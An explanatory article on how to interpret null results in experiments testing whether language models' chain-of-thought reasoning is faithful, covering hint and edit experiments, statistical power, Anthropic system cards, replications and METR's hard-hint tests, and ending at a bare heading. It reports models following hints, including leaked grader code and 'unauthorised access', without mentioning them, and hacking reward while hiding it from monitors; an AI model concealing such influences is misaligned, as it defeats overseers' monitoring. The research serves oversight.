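# Interpreting null results in tests of whether chain-of-thought reasoning is faithful

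## What the experiments measure and what counts as a null result

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text in which a language model appears to reason toward its final answer before giving it. At first people obtained it by prompting models with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now also train models, called reasoning models, to write such text at length before they answer or act. The text looks like an explanation of the answer. To test whether it is one, researchers mostly add a misleading suggestion to the question or damage the written reasoning, then check whether the answer changes. Often it does not. An experiment has a null result when it detects no change, no difference or no case of the kind it looked for. Null results in this field are hard to interpret because quite different causes can leave an answer unchanged.

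### Chain of thought and faithfulness

Nobody can directly read the numbers that make up a large model's internal computation, but its chain of thought is usually in ordinary language. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) want to use this for safety by having an automated monitor read the reasoning and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. They report that models exploiting flaws in their training often write in their reasoning that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". They also give two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. Hard tasks may require it, because the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current models) can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row internally and needs written text for longer sequences. On easier tasks, the model may only have a tendency to do it, which later training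 could remove. The usual faithfulness tests rely on simple question answering and, as Korbak and colleagues point out, do not distinguish between these two reasons.

Others read the reasoning as an account of why the model answered as it did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

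Both uses depend on faithfulness, the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. Most of this literature cites a definition from before chain-of-thought prompting, in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). The paper discusses explanations of language systems in general, and calls an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Its example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An obviously bad explanation would be better for the judge than one that sounds right but doesn't describe how the program reached its prediction.

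Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested by experiment. They add that every explanation simplifies, so with enough effort somebody will find a case in which the explanation does not match the model's process. For this reason, they asked for a measure of how faithful explanations are on a given task, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. On a graded measure, a search that finds no unfaithful case can at best show that such cases are rare among the questions tried.

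### Two experiments on one question

In an invented exam question, a library lends 240 books in a week. A quarter of them are children's books, and a third of those are picture books. How many picture books did the library lend? The options are (A) 20, (B) 60, (C) 80 and (D) 180. Without intervention, the model writes that a quarter of 240 is 60 and a third of 60 is 20, and answers (A).

In the hint experiment, the researcher adds a hint, which is any text that points to one answer, to the question: "My maths teacher thinks the answer is (C)." This question is eligible, meaning that it could show an effect, because the model gave a different answer without the hint. If the model now answers (C), it has followed the hint. The follow rate is the share of eligible questions on which this happens. The researcher then reads the chain of thought for each hint-following answer. A faithful one would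 give the teacher's opinion as the reason for the answer, while an unfaithful one might calculate that a third of the 240 books are picture books, which makes 80, without mentioning the teacher. The mention rate is the share of hint-following answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

A second language model, the judge, usually reads the chain of thought, and its written instructions affect the measured rate. *Lie to Me* (2026) told its judges to answer yes only if the hint was a reason for the answer. A chain of thought that mentioned the hint and then dismissed it, or checked it independently, counted as a no. The study also cut each chain of thought to 4,000 characters before the judges saw it, so they could not credit an acknowledgement in the part that was removed.

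The other experiment makes an edit to the chain of thought, called a CoT intervention, and leaves the question unchanged. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four of these interventions on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The four would apply to the library question as follows.

- Truncation: the researcher keeps "a quarter of 240 is 60", deletes the rest, and asks for the answer at once.
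- An inserted mistake: the sentence becomes "a quarter of 240 is 180", and the model writes the remainder from there. If it takes a third of 180 it arrives at 60 and answers (B).
- Filler text: a row of dots replaces the whole chain of thought.
- A paraphrase: another model rewords the opening without seeing the question, and the original model continues.

If the answer changes with the edit, it depended on the content of the chain of thought. This dependence, called reliance, varied widely in this study. Having the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time for a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time for three sets of school science questions.

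The two experiments measure different properties. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once the chain of thought is known, and necessary if disturbing the chain of thought changes the answer. The hint experiment looks for failures of completeness, in which something in the prompt changes the answer but leaves no trace in the chain of thought. Edits to the chain of thought provide evidence about necessity.

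A chain of thought can do badly on one test and well on the other. Suppose the teacher's remark leads the model to write "a third of the 240 books", and that sentence then leads it to 80. The text fails the mention test because it omits the teacher, yet the written arithmetic produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that unmentioned hints can act through the chain of thought, and they argue that the mention test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the mention test flagged as unfaithful were rated faithful by other measures. Even a positive result on the mention test is therefore open to dispute, and a null result does not show how the same model would do under edits.

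### Three null results that point in different directions

Suppose a researcher runs both experiments on 200 eligible questions like the one about the library, and also searches the model's ordinary chains of thought on the same questions for unfaithful cases. The counts below are invented.

| Procedure, on 200 questions | Count | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hint | 4 answers switch to the hinted option; 1 of the 4 chains of thought mentions the hint | Too little to score |
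| Insert a mistake into the chain of thought | 6 answers change | Evidence against faithfulness |
| Search for unfaithful reasoning | 0 cases found | Evidence for faithfulness |

All three counts are at or near zero, and people draw three different conclusions from them.

When the model ignores the hint on most questions, the mention test has few answers to assess. It applies only where the hint changed the answer, which excludes 196 of the 200 questions and leaves a mention rate of one in four. On the excluded questions, the model may have been sure of its own arithmetic, wary of the teacher, or unable to use the hint. In none of these cases does the result show what its chain of thought would have looked like had the hint worked, so these questions don't support a verdict on faithfulness either way. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that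 models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of instances, and that earlier work had counted all of these as faithful. In the invented study, that rule would turn a mention rate of 25% into a faithfulness score of 98.5%, since 197 of the 200 answers would pass. The same paper instead treats silence about an ignored hint as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too harsh under the definition given above, because a faithful account doesn't have to include a hint that played no part in producing the answer.

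If an answer stays the same after the chain of thought is edited, researchers usually count that against the model. Lanham and colleagues take it as a sign of post hoc reasoning, which the model produces after the conclusion is already fixed. They argue that if the text makes no difference to the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to describe how the model reached that answer. Korbak and colleagues likewise write that a low rate of change could mean that the chain of thought is "confabulated or performative". But Lanham and colleagues also say that post hoc reasoning may still be faithful. For example, a model could work out 20 internally by taking a quarter of 240 and then a third of the result, and afterwards write down those same two steps. The text would be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it. The answer could also stay the same because the model noticed that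 a quarter of 240 is not 180 and corrected the error, or because it recalled the answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes recall as the explanation for many factual questions.

What an unchanged answer means also depends on the edit. A model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer when the reasoning is truncated or mistakes are inserted, but not when a paraphrase keeps the content intact. When paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, Lanham and colleagues counted this null result in the model's favour, as a sign that its answers did not depend on information hidden in the phrasing. This interpretation requires that the paraphrase preserve the meaning. Resck and colleagues' paraphrases did not preserve it and changed the answer twice as often as their inserted mistakes did, and they reclassified paraphrasing as a form of corruption.

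Whether a result counts as null also depends on how the study measures a change in the answer. An edit can lower the probability that the model gives to option (A) from 95% to 55%, which leaves (A) as the most likely answer. A study that records only the chosen letter would report a null result, while Resck and colleagues, who mainly record the fall in probability, would report an effect.

How much a null result should reassure us depends on how many cases the researchers examined, what they were looking for, and whether their method would have detected it. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) detected no use of shortcuts in one set of runs with neutrally framed prompts. It concludes only that these runs do not support one particular explanation of a bias it had measured elsewhere, not that the model takes no shortcuts.

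### Absence of evidence

Medical statisticians faced the same problem long before. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the treatments were equally good. A nonsignificant result usually shows only that the trial did not find a difference, not that none exists. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, makes the general point that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

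Altman and Bland give the example of a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation reported with it had shown that 1,800 were needed. Its statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, was 5% for the difference the researchers considered worthwhile. A test at the conventional threshold finds a difference about 5% of the time even when none exists, so this trial was hardly more likely to find a difference if there was one than if there was not. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

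A confidence interval, the range of values for the true effect that are reasonably compatible with the data, would have shown how uncertain the result was. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In the trial, the interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. In the invented hint experiment, the model mentioned the hint in one of the four cases where it switched its answer, which gives an interval for the mention rate from under 1% to about 81%. That result could have come from a model that almost never mentions the hint or from one that usually does.

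A high-powered study that finds nothing is good evidence against an effect of the size it could detect, and a larger sample narrows the range of effects that remain possible. *Missing data as data* gives a rough rule for an event that never occurs in a sample: the 95% interval for its true rate runs from zero to three divided by the number of cases. If a search finds no unfaithful cases in 200, the upper limit is 1.5%, and if it finds none in 2,000, the limit is 0.15%. These limits assume that the sampled questions resemble the ones of interest and that the search detects every unfaithful case. If it missed half of them, the limit for 200 cases would be about 3%.

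The inserted mistakes in the table have a different problem, which is that the result doesn't show whether the model ignored the text, recalled the answer or repaired the error. The answer changed on 6 of 200 questions, which gives an interval of roughly 1% to 6%. That is narrow enough for most purposes, and testing more questions would narrow it further without distinguishing between these explanations.

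A larger sample doesn't help with a ceiling effect either, where a measure is so near its limit that a real effect has little or no room to appear. On the easiest science questions in their study, Lanham and colleagues found that the model scored 96% both with and without a chain of thought. However much the model used its reasoning, accuracy could rise by at most four points, and testing ten times as many equally easy questions would not change that limit.

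## Hints that newer Claude models were said to ignore

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a new Claude model used hints much less than earlier ones had. Later that year it said it no longer had a working faithfulness test for its recent models. The mention test has nothing to score if a model ignores every hint. A 2026 replication tested thirty models, ten of them from Anthropic, and found that all thirty still followed hints. But for some models and some kinds of hint, it had so few eligible questions that the mention rate remains very uncertain.

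### Six ways to give away an answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added features to the prompt that favoured one option, such as an answer suggested by an expert. The models' answers shifted toward that option, but their chains of thought did not mention the added feature.

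Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and from GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. Some hints pointed to the correct answer and others to a wrong one. There were six kinds, which would look like this if they pointed to option (C):

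- Sycophancy: the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (C).
- Consistency: the researchers write an earlier turn of the conversation in which the model has already answered (C).
- Visual pattern: a black square marks the chosen option in ten worked examples, and then marks (C) in the real question.
- Metadata: a block of tags next to the question lists (C) as the answer.
- Grader code: a fragment of a checking program accepts only (C).
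- Unauthorised access: a message tells the model that it has gained access to the system, that the correct answer is (C), and that it may decide whether to use this.

Averaged over the six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that followed it, and R1 in 39%, according to Anthropic's summary. For the more worrying kinds, such as unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found lower mention rates on harder questions. In relative terms, Claude's rate was 44% lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower.

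Anthropic lists several limits of these results. One is that the questions were not hard enough for the models to need a chain of thought, and hints that take written reasoning to decode may produce different results. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a hint can act through the written reasoning without being mentioned there, an objection that applies to all of these figures.

### Subtracting the switches that happen by chance

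A model can give different answers to the same question. On some eligible questions, the model would have moved to (C) without the hint, so a faithful chain of thought need not mention it. Counting these cases as failures makes the mention rate too low, so Chen and colleagues correct for them.

The correction looks at how often the model moves to options that nobody hinted at. Suppose a question has n options. On an eligible question, one of them is the model's original answer and another is the hinted option, which leaves n − 2 others. Let p be the follow rate, and let q be the share of eligible questions on which the model, shown the hint, moves to one of those n − 2 others. If chance switches spread evenly over the options, each of the others receives q/(n − 2), and the hinted option should receive the same amount by chance. The share of hint-following answers that the hint really caused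 is then

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

If a model switched by chance, we would not expect it to mention the hint, so all the mentions should come from the share α of switches that the hint caused. Dividing the raw mention rate by α therefore gives the mention rate among those switches. Chen and colleagues cap this normalised score at 100%.

The counts below are invented. They assume a raw mention rate of 50% throughout and 240 eligible questions with four options each, so n − 2 is 2.

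| Answers that followed the hint | Answers that moved to another option | Expected to reach the hinted option by chance | α | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 4 | 93% | 54% |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 75% |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 33% | 100% (150% before the cap) |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 0% | undefined |
| 12 | 30 | 15 | −25% | −200% |

The correction adds four points when the hint moves 60 answers, but when it moves only 12, the score depends mostly on how many answers happened to change to the other options. That count is unreliable. If 8 of 240 answers changed to those options, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 3 to about 16, which puts the normalised score anywhere from 57% to the cap.

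The formula fails when hints move answers no more than chance does, because p then equals q/(n − 2), α is zero, and the score requires division by zero. When α is slightly above zero, the cap hides the problem by replacing a meaningless value with a perfect score. In the row with 24 other switches, the formula attributes none of the 12 answers to the hint, even though six of the chains of thought acknowledge it. Before using the normalised score on a model that rarely follows hints, a researcher should therefore show that α is clearly above zero.

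### What Anthropic wrote about its newer models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states that, in the hint experiment, Opus 4 used the hints "substantially less frequently" than previous models and "in some settings essentially not at all". Anthropic concluded that its existing assessments had become less informative. In the settings where Opus 4 sometimes used the hints, it mentioned them about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

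Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September, makes the broader claim that Anthropic had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its best earlier evaluations had relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, and it called the results "not meaningful". The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, which followed in October, gives the same reason for having no trusted measure and adds that Anthropic did not believe faithfulness was currently "load-bearing for safety".

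The May statement reports a null result about the use of hints, limited to certain settings. The two later statements are about the test itself, which Anthropic considered unusable because the behaviour it depends on had become rare. None of this is evidence that the newer models' reasoning is faithful, and Anthropic didn't claim that it was. Anthropic did write that it expected Sonnet 4.5 to be reasonably faithful, because its staff had reviewed a significant part of the data from late in training and a smaller set of test transcripts, and had found no case where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model went on to do. Anthropic does not say how many transcripts the staff reviewed or how often such a review would catch a misleading one, and without both numbers nobody can work out how common misleading reasoning could still be.

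The passages on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also give no follow rates or counts of eligible questions. "Essentially not at all" could describe 0 answers out of 50, which is compatible with a true follow rate of 7%, or 3 out of 2,000, which would rule out a rate that high.

Neither card's changelog mentions the statements about faithfulness. The Opus 4 changelog, which runs to September 2, 2025, records corrected coding results, an added footnote and formatting changes. The Sonnet 4.5 changelog has one entry, from October 10, 2025, which corrects an author's name in a footnote. All of these entries predate the 2026 replication, whose author called the statements a mistake and expected Anthropic to correct them.

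### The replication on thirty models

The replication used the same six kinds of hint, though its sycophancy hint gave the user's own opinion instead of a professor's. Anthropic had released prompts for three of them, and the researcher rebuilt the other three from the wording in the original paper. The thirty models were ten Claude models, ten GPT models from OpenAI, four Gemini models from Google and six reasoning models with open weights. Every model answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA. On MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 2,994 questions and the other models 250 or 500. A person designed nearly all the experiments and an AI agent ran them. The author estimated about an 85% chance that all the basic conclusions are right.

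The newer Claude models followed hints less often than the older models in the original study, but far more often than "essentially not at all". The rate depended on two factors that the system cards don't separate.

The result depends partly on the kind of hint. When the hint was wrong, Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed the user's opinion, but it followed the black square on 24% of eligible questions and the leaked grader code more than any other hint. A team that tested only the user's opinion would have reported that the model ignores hints, but the same team would have reported that the experiment still works if it had tested only the grader code. These results fit the Opus 4 card, which limits its claim to "some settings", better than they fit the Sonnet 4.5 card.

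How often the models followed a hint also varied with whether it was correct. Sonnet 4.5 followed correct hints quite often and wrong ones much less, and the other models showed the same difference. Part of this difference comes from which questions are eligible, so it does not by itself show that the models check hints and reject wrong ones. A correct hint can only change the answer on a question that the model got wrong by itself, where it was probably less sure, while wrong hints mostly come with questions that the model had answered correctly. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the hint's correctness with that of the model's confidence. Confidence seems to matter, since almost every model followed wrong hints more often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU.

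Fable 5 followed wrong hints more often than any other Claude model, so the follow rate has not fallen with every release. The newest GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash models followed wrong hints at least as often as any Claude model.

### Few questions for correct hints

The number of eligible questions also limits how precise the results are. If a model answers 90% of 250 questions correctly without a hint, a correct hint could change its answer on only 25. In the replication, most models had between 14 and 63 eligible MMLU questions for correct hints. Sonnet 4.5 had 238, because it answered the full set. On GPQA, the range was 11 to 83. For wrong hints, nearly the whole set was eligible.

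If a model ignored a hint on all 14 eligible questions, its true follow rate could still be as high as 23%. If it followed the hint on all 14 and mentioned it on 7, the 95% interval for its mention rate would run from 23% to 77%. Each question appeared with all six hints, which gives 84 measurements, but they are not independent, because a model that is unsure about a question will tend to switch its answer under several of the hints.

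The replication nevertheless reports that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Noise would not produce a gap in the same direction for all thirty, but a bias that affects every model could, and there are two candidates.

The first is re-asking. A model sometimes gets a question right on the second attempt after failing it on the first, and if a correct hint is present, the switch is counted as an effect of the hint. When the researcher repeated questions the models had got wrong, without any hint, Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly about 15% of the time and Opus 4.1 about 31%. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, raises the same concern about Anthropic's original experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*.

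Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and with a correct hint it switches to the right answer on 40 of them. If it would have made 15 of those switches without the hint, the hint caused only 25. Even if all 25 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the raw mention rate is 63%. The chance correction hardly helps because it assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, whereas a model that reconsiders a question tends to arrive at the correct answer, which here is also the hinted one. If only 4 answers move to the two remaining options, the correction attributes 2 of the 40 switches to chance instead of 15, and gives a score of 66% when the true figure is 100%.

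To check for this, the researcher sampled each such question five times without a hint and dropped any that the model got right at least once, which removed about 41% of them. The median gap fell from 34 to 19 points. Five attempts don't fully remove the problem, because a model with a 10% chance of solving a question will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. METR required ten failures, which lowers that chance to 35%, and used mathematics questions with whole-number answers to rule out lucky guesses.

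The second candidate is the judge's criteria, which required both that the chain of thought mention the hint and that the answer depend on it. When the hint is correct, a model can mention it and then work out the same answer properly, which makes dependence hard to establish. Scoring mentions alone reduced the median gap to 21 points. The replication reports the two checks separately, and each removes about two fifths of the gap. If their effects don't overlap, applying both might leave only a small difference.

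### R1 and the choice of judge

METR repeated Anthropic's experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within error. In the 2026 replication, however, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and acknowledged them far more often.

The researcher ran R1 through two hosting companies, and the results agreed within noise, so a faulty copy of the model at one company is unlikely to explain the lower follow rate. The cause remains unknown. Chen and colleagues had used temperature 0, which is meant to make a model give the same output every time, but R1's outputs at that setting varied a great deal in the replication. This instability may have contributed to the original figure.

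The choice of judge model is a likelier explanation for the difference in mention rate. Given the same chains of thought, Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, found far fewer acknowledgements than the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, and its mention rate was close to the published one. The judges' instructions mattered much less. An early version told judges to lean toward "unfaithful" when in doubt, and removing this usually changed the results by less than one percentage point, though by about four for Claude 3 Opus.

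Two of R1's answers show what the judges disagreed about. One question concerned a competent elderly patient who refuses insulin. In its reasoning, R1 argued repeatedly for respecting her refusal, option (C), while noting several times that the leaked code accepted only (B). Its final answer was (B). Opus 4.8 ruled that the answer depended on the hint, and Claude 3 Opus ruled that it didn't, because the reasoning had argued against using the code. In the other case, R1 worked out the legal answer to a question about a contract and then noted that the metadata confirmed it. This time Claude 3 Opus ruled that R1 had used the hint to reach its answer, while Opus 4.8 ruled that R1 had reached it independently.

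In both cases the judges agreed that the text mentioned the hint but disagreed about whether the answer depended on it. That is a causal question, which nobody can settle by reading the text, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave. The judges would be more consistent if they were asked only whether the text mentions the hint, but they would then also credit a chain of thought that names the hint in passing and misdescribes its role.

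The newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication show users only a summary of their reasoning. A judge who finds no mention of the hint therefore can't tell whether it was missing from the full reasoning or only from the summary.

### The same 10,276 answers under different judges

The largest set of hint-following answers comes from *Lie to Me*, in which Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. He used 300 questions from MMLU and the 198 from GPQA Diamond, and all his hints pointed to wrong answers. The models followed the five kinds of text hint 10,276 times in total. They followed a sixth kind, in which he reordered the options instead of adding a mark, only 186 times.

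Young scored all 10,276 answers in two main ways. In the first, a program counted a chain of thought as mentioning the hint if it contained a phrase such as "the professor said", and three judge models voted on the rest. This gave an overall mention rate of 82.6%. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case and decided whether the answer depended on the hint. This gave 69.7%. If the answers are independent, the sampling error of either figure is only about one percentage point, so the 12.9-point difference between the two methods is over ten times as large.

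The two methods differ more on some kinds of hint than they do overall. For sycophancy hints, the first method gave a mention rate of 97.3% and the second gave 53.9%. A chain of thought that discusses the professor's view at all almost always contains a phrase the program searches for, whether or not the view decided the answer. For metadata hints, the first method gave the lower rate, 60.4% against 69.9%. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three classifiers on these answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was as low as 0.06 on sycophancy hints.

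The table shows the four models that followed hints most often and the four that followed them least often. Its follow rates are slightly lower than they would be under the definition used here, because Young divided by all hinted questions, including a few on which the model had already chosen the hinted option.

| Model | Followed the hint | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mention rate, phrases and panel |
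|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 26.3% | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 24.9% | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | 91.2% |

In *Lie to Me*, the ranking of the 12 models changes with the method, although the paper describes it as stable. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last either way, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from first under one method to seventh under the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. Comparisons of how faithful models are should therefore include which judge was used.

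The published mention rates for R1 are now 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%. Young gives three likely reasons why his results differ from the original ones: his hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. According to the thirty-model replication, its results for R1 closely match Young's.

The results also depend on whether the judge reads the model's reasoning or its answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Researchers who saw only the answers would have concluded that this model never acknowledges a hint.

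### What a low follow rate measures

Suppose a newer model follows the hint on 12 of 240 eligible questions (5%), and 6 of those 12 chains of thought mention the hint. The exact 95% interval for the follow rate is 2.6% to 8.6%, so the experiment has measured susceptibility to this hint quite well. The interval for the mention rate is much wider, from about 21% to 79%.

The other 228 questions, on which the model resisted the hint, add nothing to the second estimate. To estimate a mention rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, the researcher needs about 96 hint-following answers. If the model follows the hint 5% of the time, that takes around 1,900 eligible questions. All 198 questions in GPQA Diamond would supply only about ten hint-following answers.

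The follow rate can't stand in for the mention rate, because susceptibility and faithfulness aren't closely enough related. In Young's study, MiniMax-M2.5 and Seed-1.6-Flash followed hints at nearly the same low rate, but their mention rates under the same judge were 33 points apart. R1 followed hints twice as often as MiniMax-M2.5 but acknowledged them about equally often. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar mismatch among newer models. Gemini 3 Flash was the most susceptible to a simple hint but only average at concealing it, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most but was only moderately susceptible.

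Chen and colleagues rewarded Claude for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to, until it did so more than 99% of the time. Anthropic reports that, in most of the test settings, the model mentioned using the hints in under 2% of its chains of thought.

A low follow rate does limit how often a hint changes an answer without being acknowledged, which matters for safety. Even a model that never acknowledged hints couldn't do this more often than it followed them. In the example it happened on 6 of 240 questions, or 2.5%, with an interval from about 1% to 5%. That is reassuring about the kind of hint tested, but the limit doesn't carry over to other influences. Sonnet 4.5, for example, was nearly immune to the user's opinion but quite susceptible to the leaked code.

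A model can also look more faithful than its predecessor just because it follows a different mix of hints. In Young's study, Claude Sonnet 4 found mention rates of 53.9% for sycophantic hints and 77.7% for hints about the grader. At those rates, an older model that follows 50 hints of each kind would have a combined mention rate of 66%. A newer model that follows only 5 sycophantic hints but still follows 50 about the grader would have a combined rate of 76%, although it mentions each kind at the same rate as the older model. Comparing models one kind of hint at a time avoids this problem but leaves even fewer answers in each group.

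Researchers can try to raise the follow rate instead. In METR's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many hints more than 85% of the time, so the team wrote a prompt that made the Claude models use them in at least 95% of cases. METR did this partly because the few answers that follow a hint unprompted may be unusual. If whatever leads a model to use a hint also makes it less likely to mention the hint, scoring only those answers overstates how often it leaves hints unmentioned. METR acknowledges that its prompt could have the opposite effect, since a model told to use a hint may be more likely to mention it. The 2026 replication recommends harder questions, on which hints can change more answers. But Chen and colleagues found lower mention rates on harder questions, so rates from such questions are not directly comparable with their MMLU figures.

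## Hints too hard to use without written reasoning

Most of the hints described so far name the answer outright. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is (C)" without any written reasoning, so it loses nothing by leaving the hint out of its chain of thought. METR tested hints that the model had to work out before it could use them. In 21,272 runs with such hints, METR found three in which the chain of thought was plausibly unfaithful. This null result is evidence of faithfulness, but its strength depends on what METR counted as unfaithful and how many different hints it used.

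### When a hint needs a chain of thought

Suppose the hint in the library question reads: "Let A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and so on. The answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4." X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to (C).

Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, argue that a model cannot use a sufficiently complex hint without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on more models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. In their summary of the argument, post hoc reasoning need not include the real reason for an answer, but a model that cannot reach the answer in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network) has to write down intermediate steps that anyone can read.

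These situations can be distinguished by CoT necessity, which is a model's accuracy on a task with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. If a model decodes a hint 98% of the time with written reasoning and 30% of the time without, the necessity is 0.68. Guessing among four options gives about 25% accuracy, so a model that cannot decode the hint without writing out its reasoning would have a necessity of about 0.75.

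A hint that looks difficult may not require written reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues wrote some hints as long multiplications, such as 42,098 × 4,657, of which the model needs only the remainder after division by 4. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so the model can skip the full multiplication. Most models still required a chain of thought for these hints, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the necessity was at most 0.12. Without a chain of thought, most models solved small elimination puzzles, but OLMo3-32B, an open model, fell from 83% accuracy on puzzles with one constraint to 4% on puzzles with three. Researchers therefore have to test each model before claiming that a hint required written reasoning.

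### METR's search for unfaithful cases

To be sure that a model had used the hint, METR started with 199 difficult math problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that the model failed in all ten attempts without a hint. On multiple-choice questions, models change many of their answers when simply asked again. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on GPQA without hints, the model corrected 16 of its 52 errors on the second run.

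The team wrote 131 hints, 90 of them by combining 15 formats, such as a professor's remark or a fragment of grading code, with six ways of giving the target answer. One way states the number directly, and the other five require a calculation, such as 123 × 456 + 789 or the number of characters in a Latin sentence. The team wrote the other 41 hints by hand. In one of these, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. One of them remarks that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer, so the hint points to 15.

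To grade the hints, METR showed each model the hint without the mathematics problem and asked for an immediate answer, using 100 variations of each hint. It classified a hint as trivial for a model that was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought for a model that was right at most 1% of the time. The three hints copied from Anthropic's experiment were trivial for every model tested. METR dropped any hint that a model decoded less than 95% of the time with a chain of thought.

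OpenAI's o3 model then judged whether each chain of thought was faithful. METR's staff reviewed every case that o3 had marked unfaithful among the hints that a model decoded immediately no more than 70% of the time. They rejected about 80% of these cases as false alarms and confirmed nine. In two of the nine, the model seemed to have solved the mathematics problem without the hint. For hints that required a chain of thought, METR counted three unfaithful cases out of 21,272 and acknowledges that these may also be mislabelled.

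The staff did not review the cases that o3 had judged faithful, so the count also depends on how many unfaithful ones o3 missed. A person independently labelled 105 chains of thought and agreed with o3 on all of them, but only four of the 105 were unfaithful. A judge that catches four out of four could still miss up to 60% of such cases. METR says in one place that the miss rate is probably below 1% and in another that it had too few cases to measure the rate. Four cases are too few to support the first claim. Even if o3 missed 60%, the true count would be only seven or eight instead of three, less than 0.04% of the total. Missed cases therefore don't threaten the result unless o3 was much worse at recognising unfaithful reasoning about hard hints than it was on those four cases.

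### Strict and relaxed faithfulness

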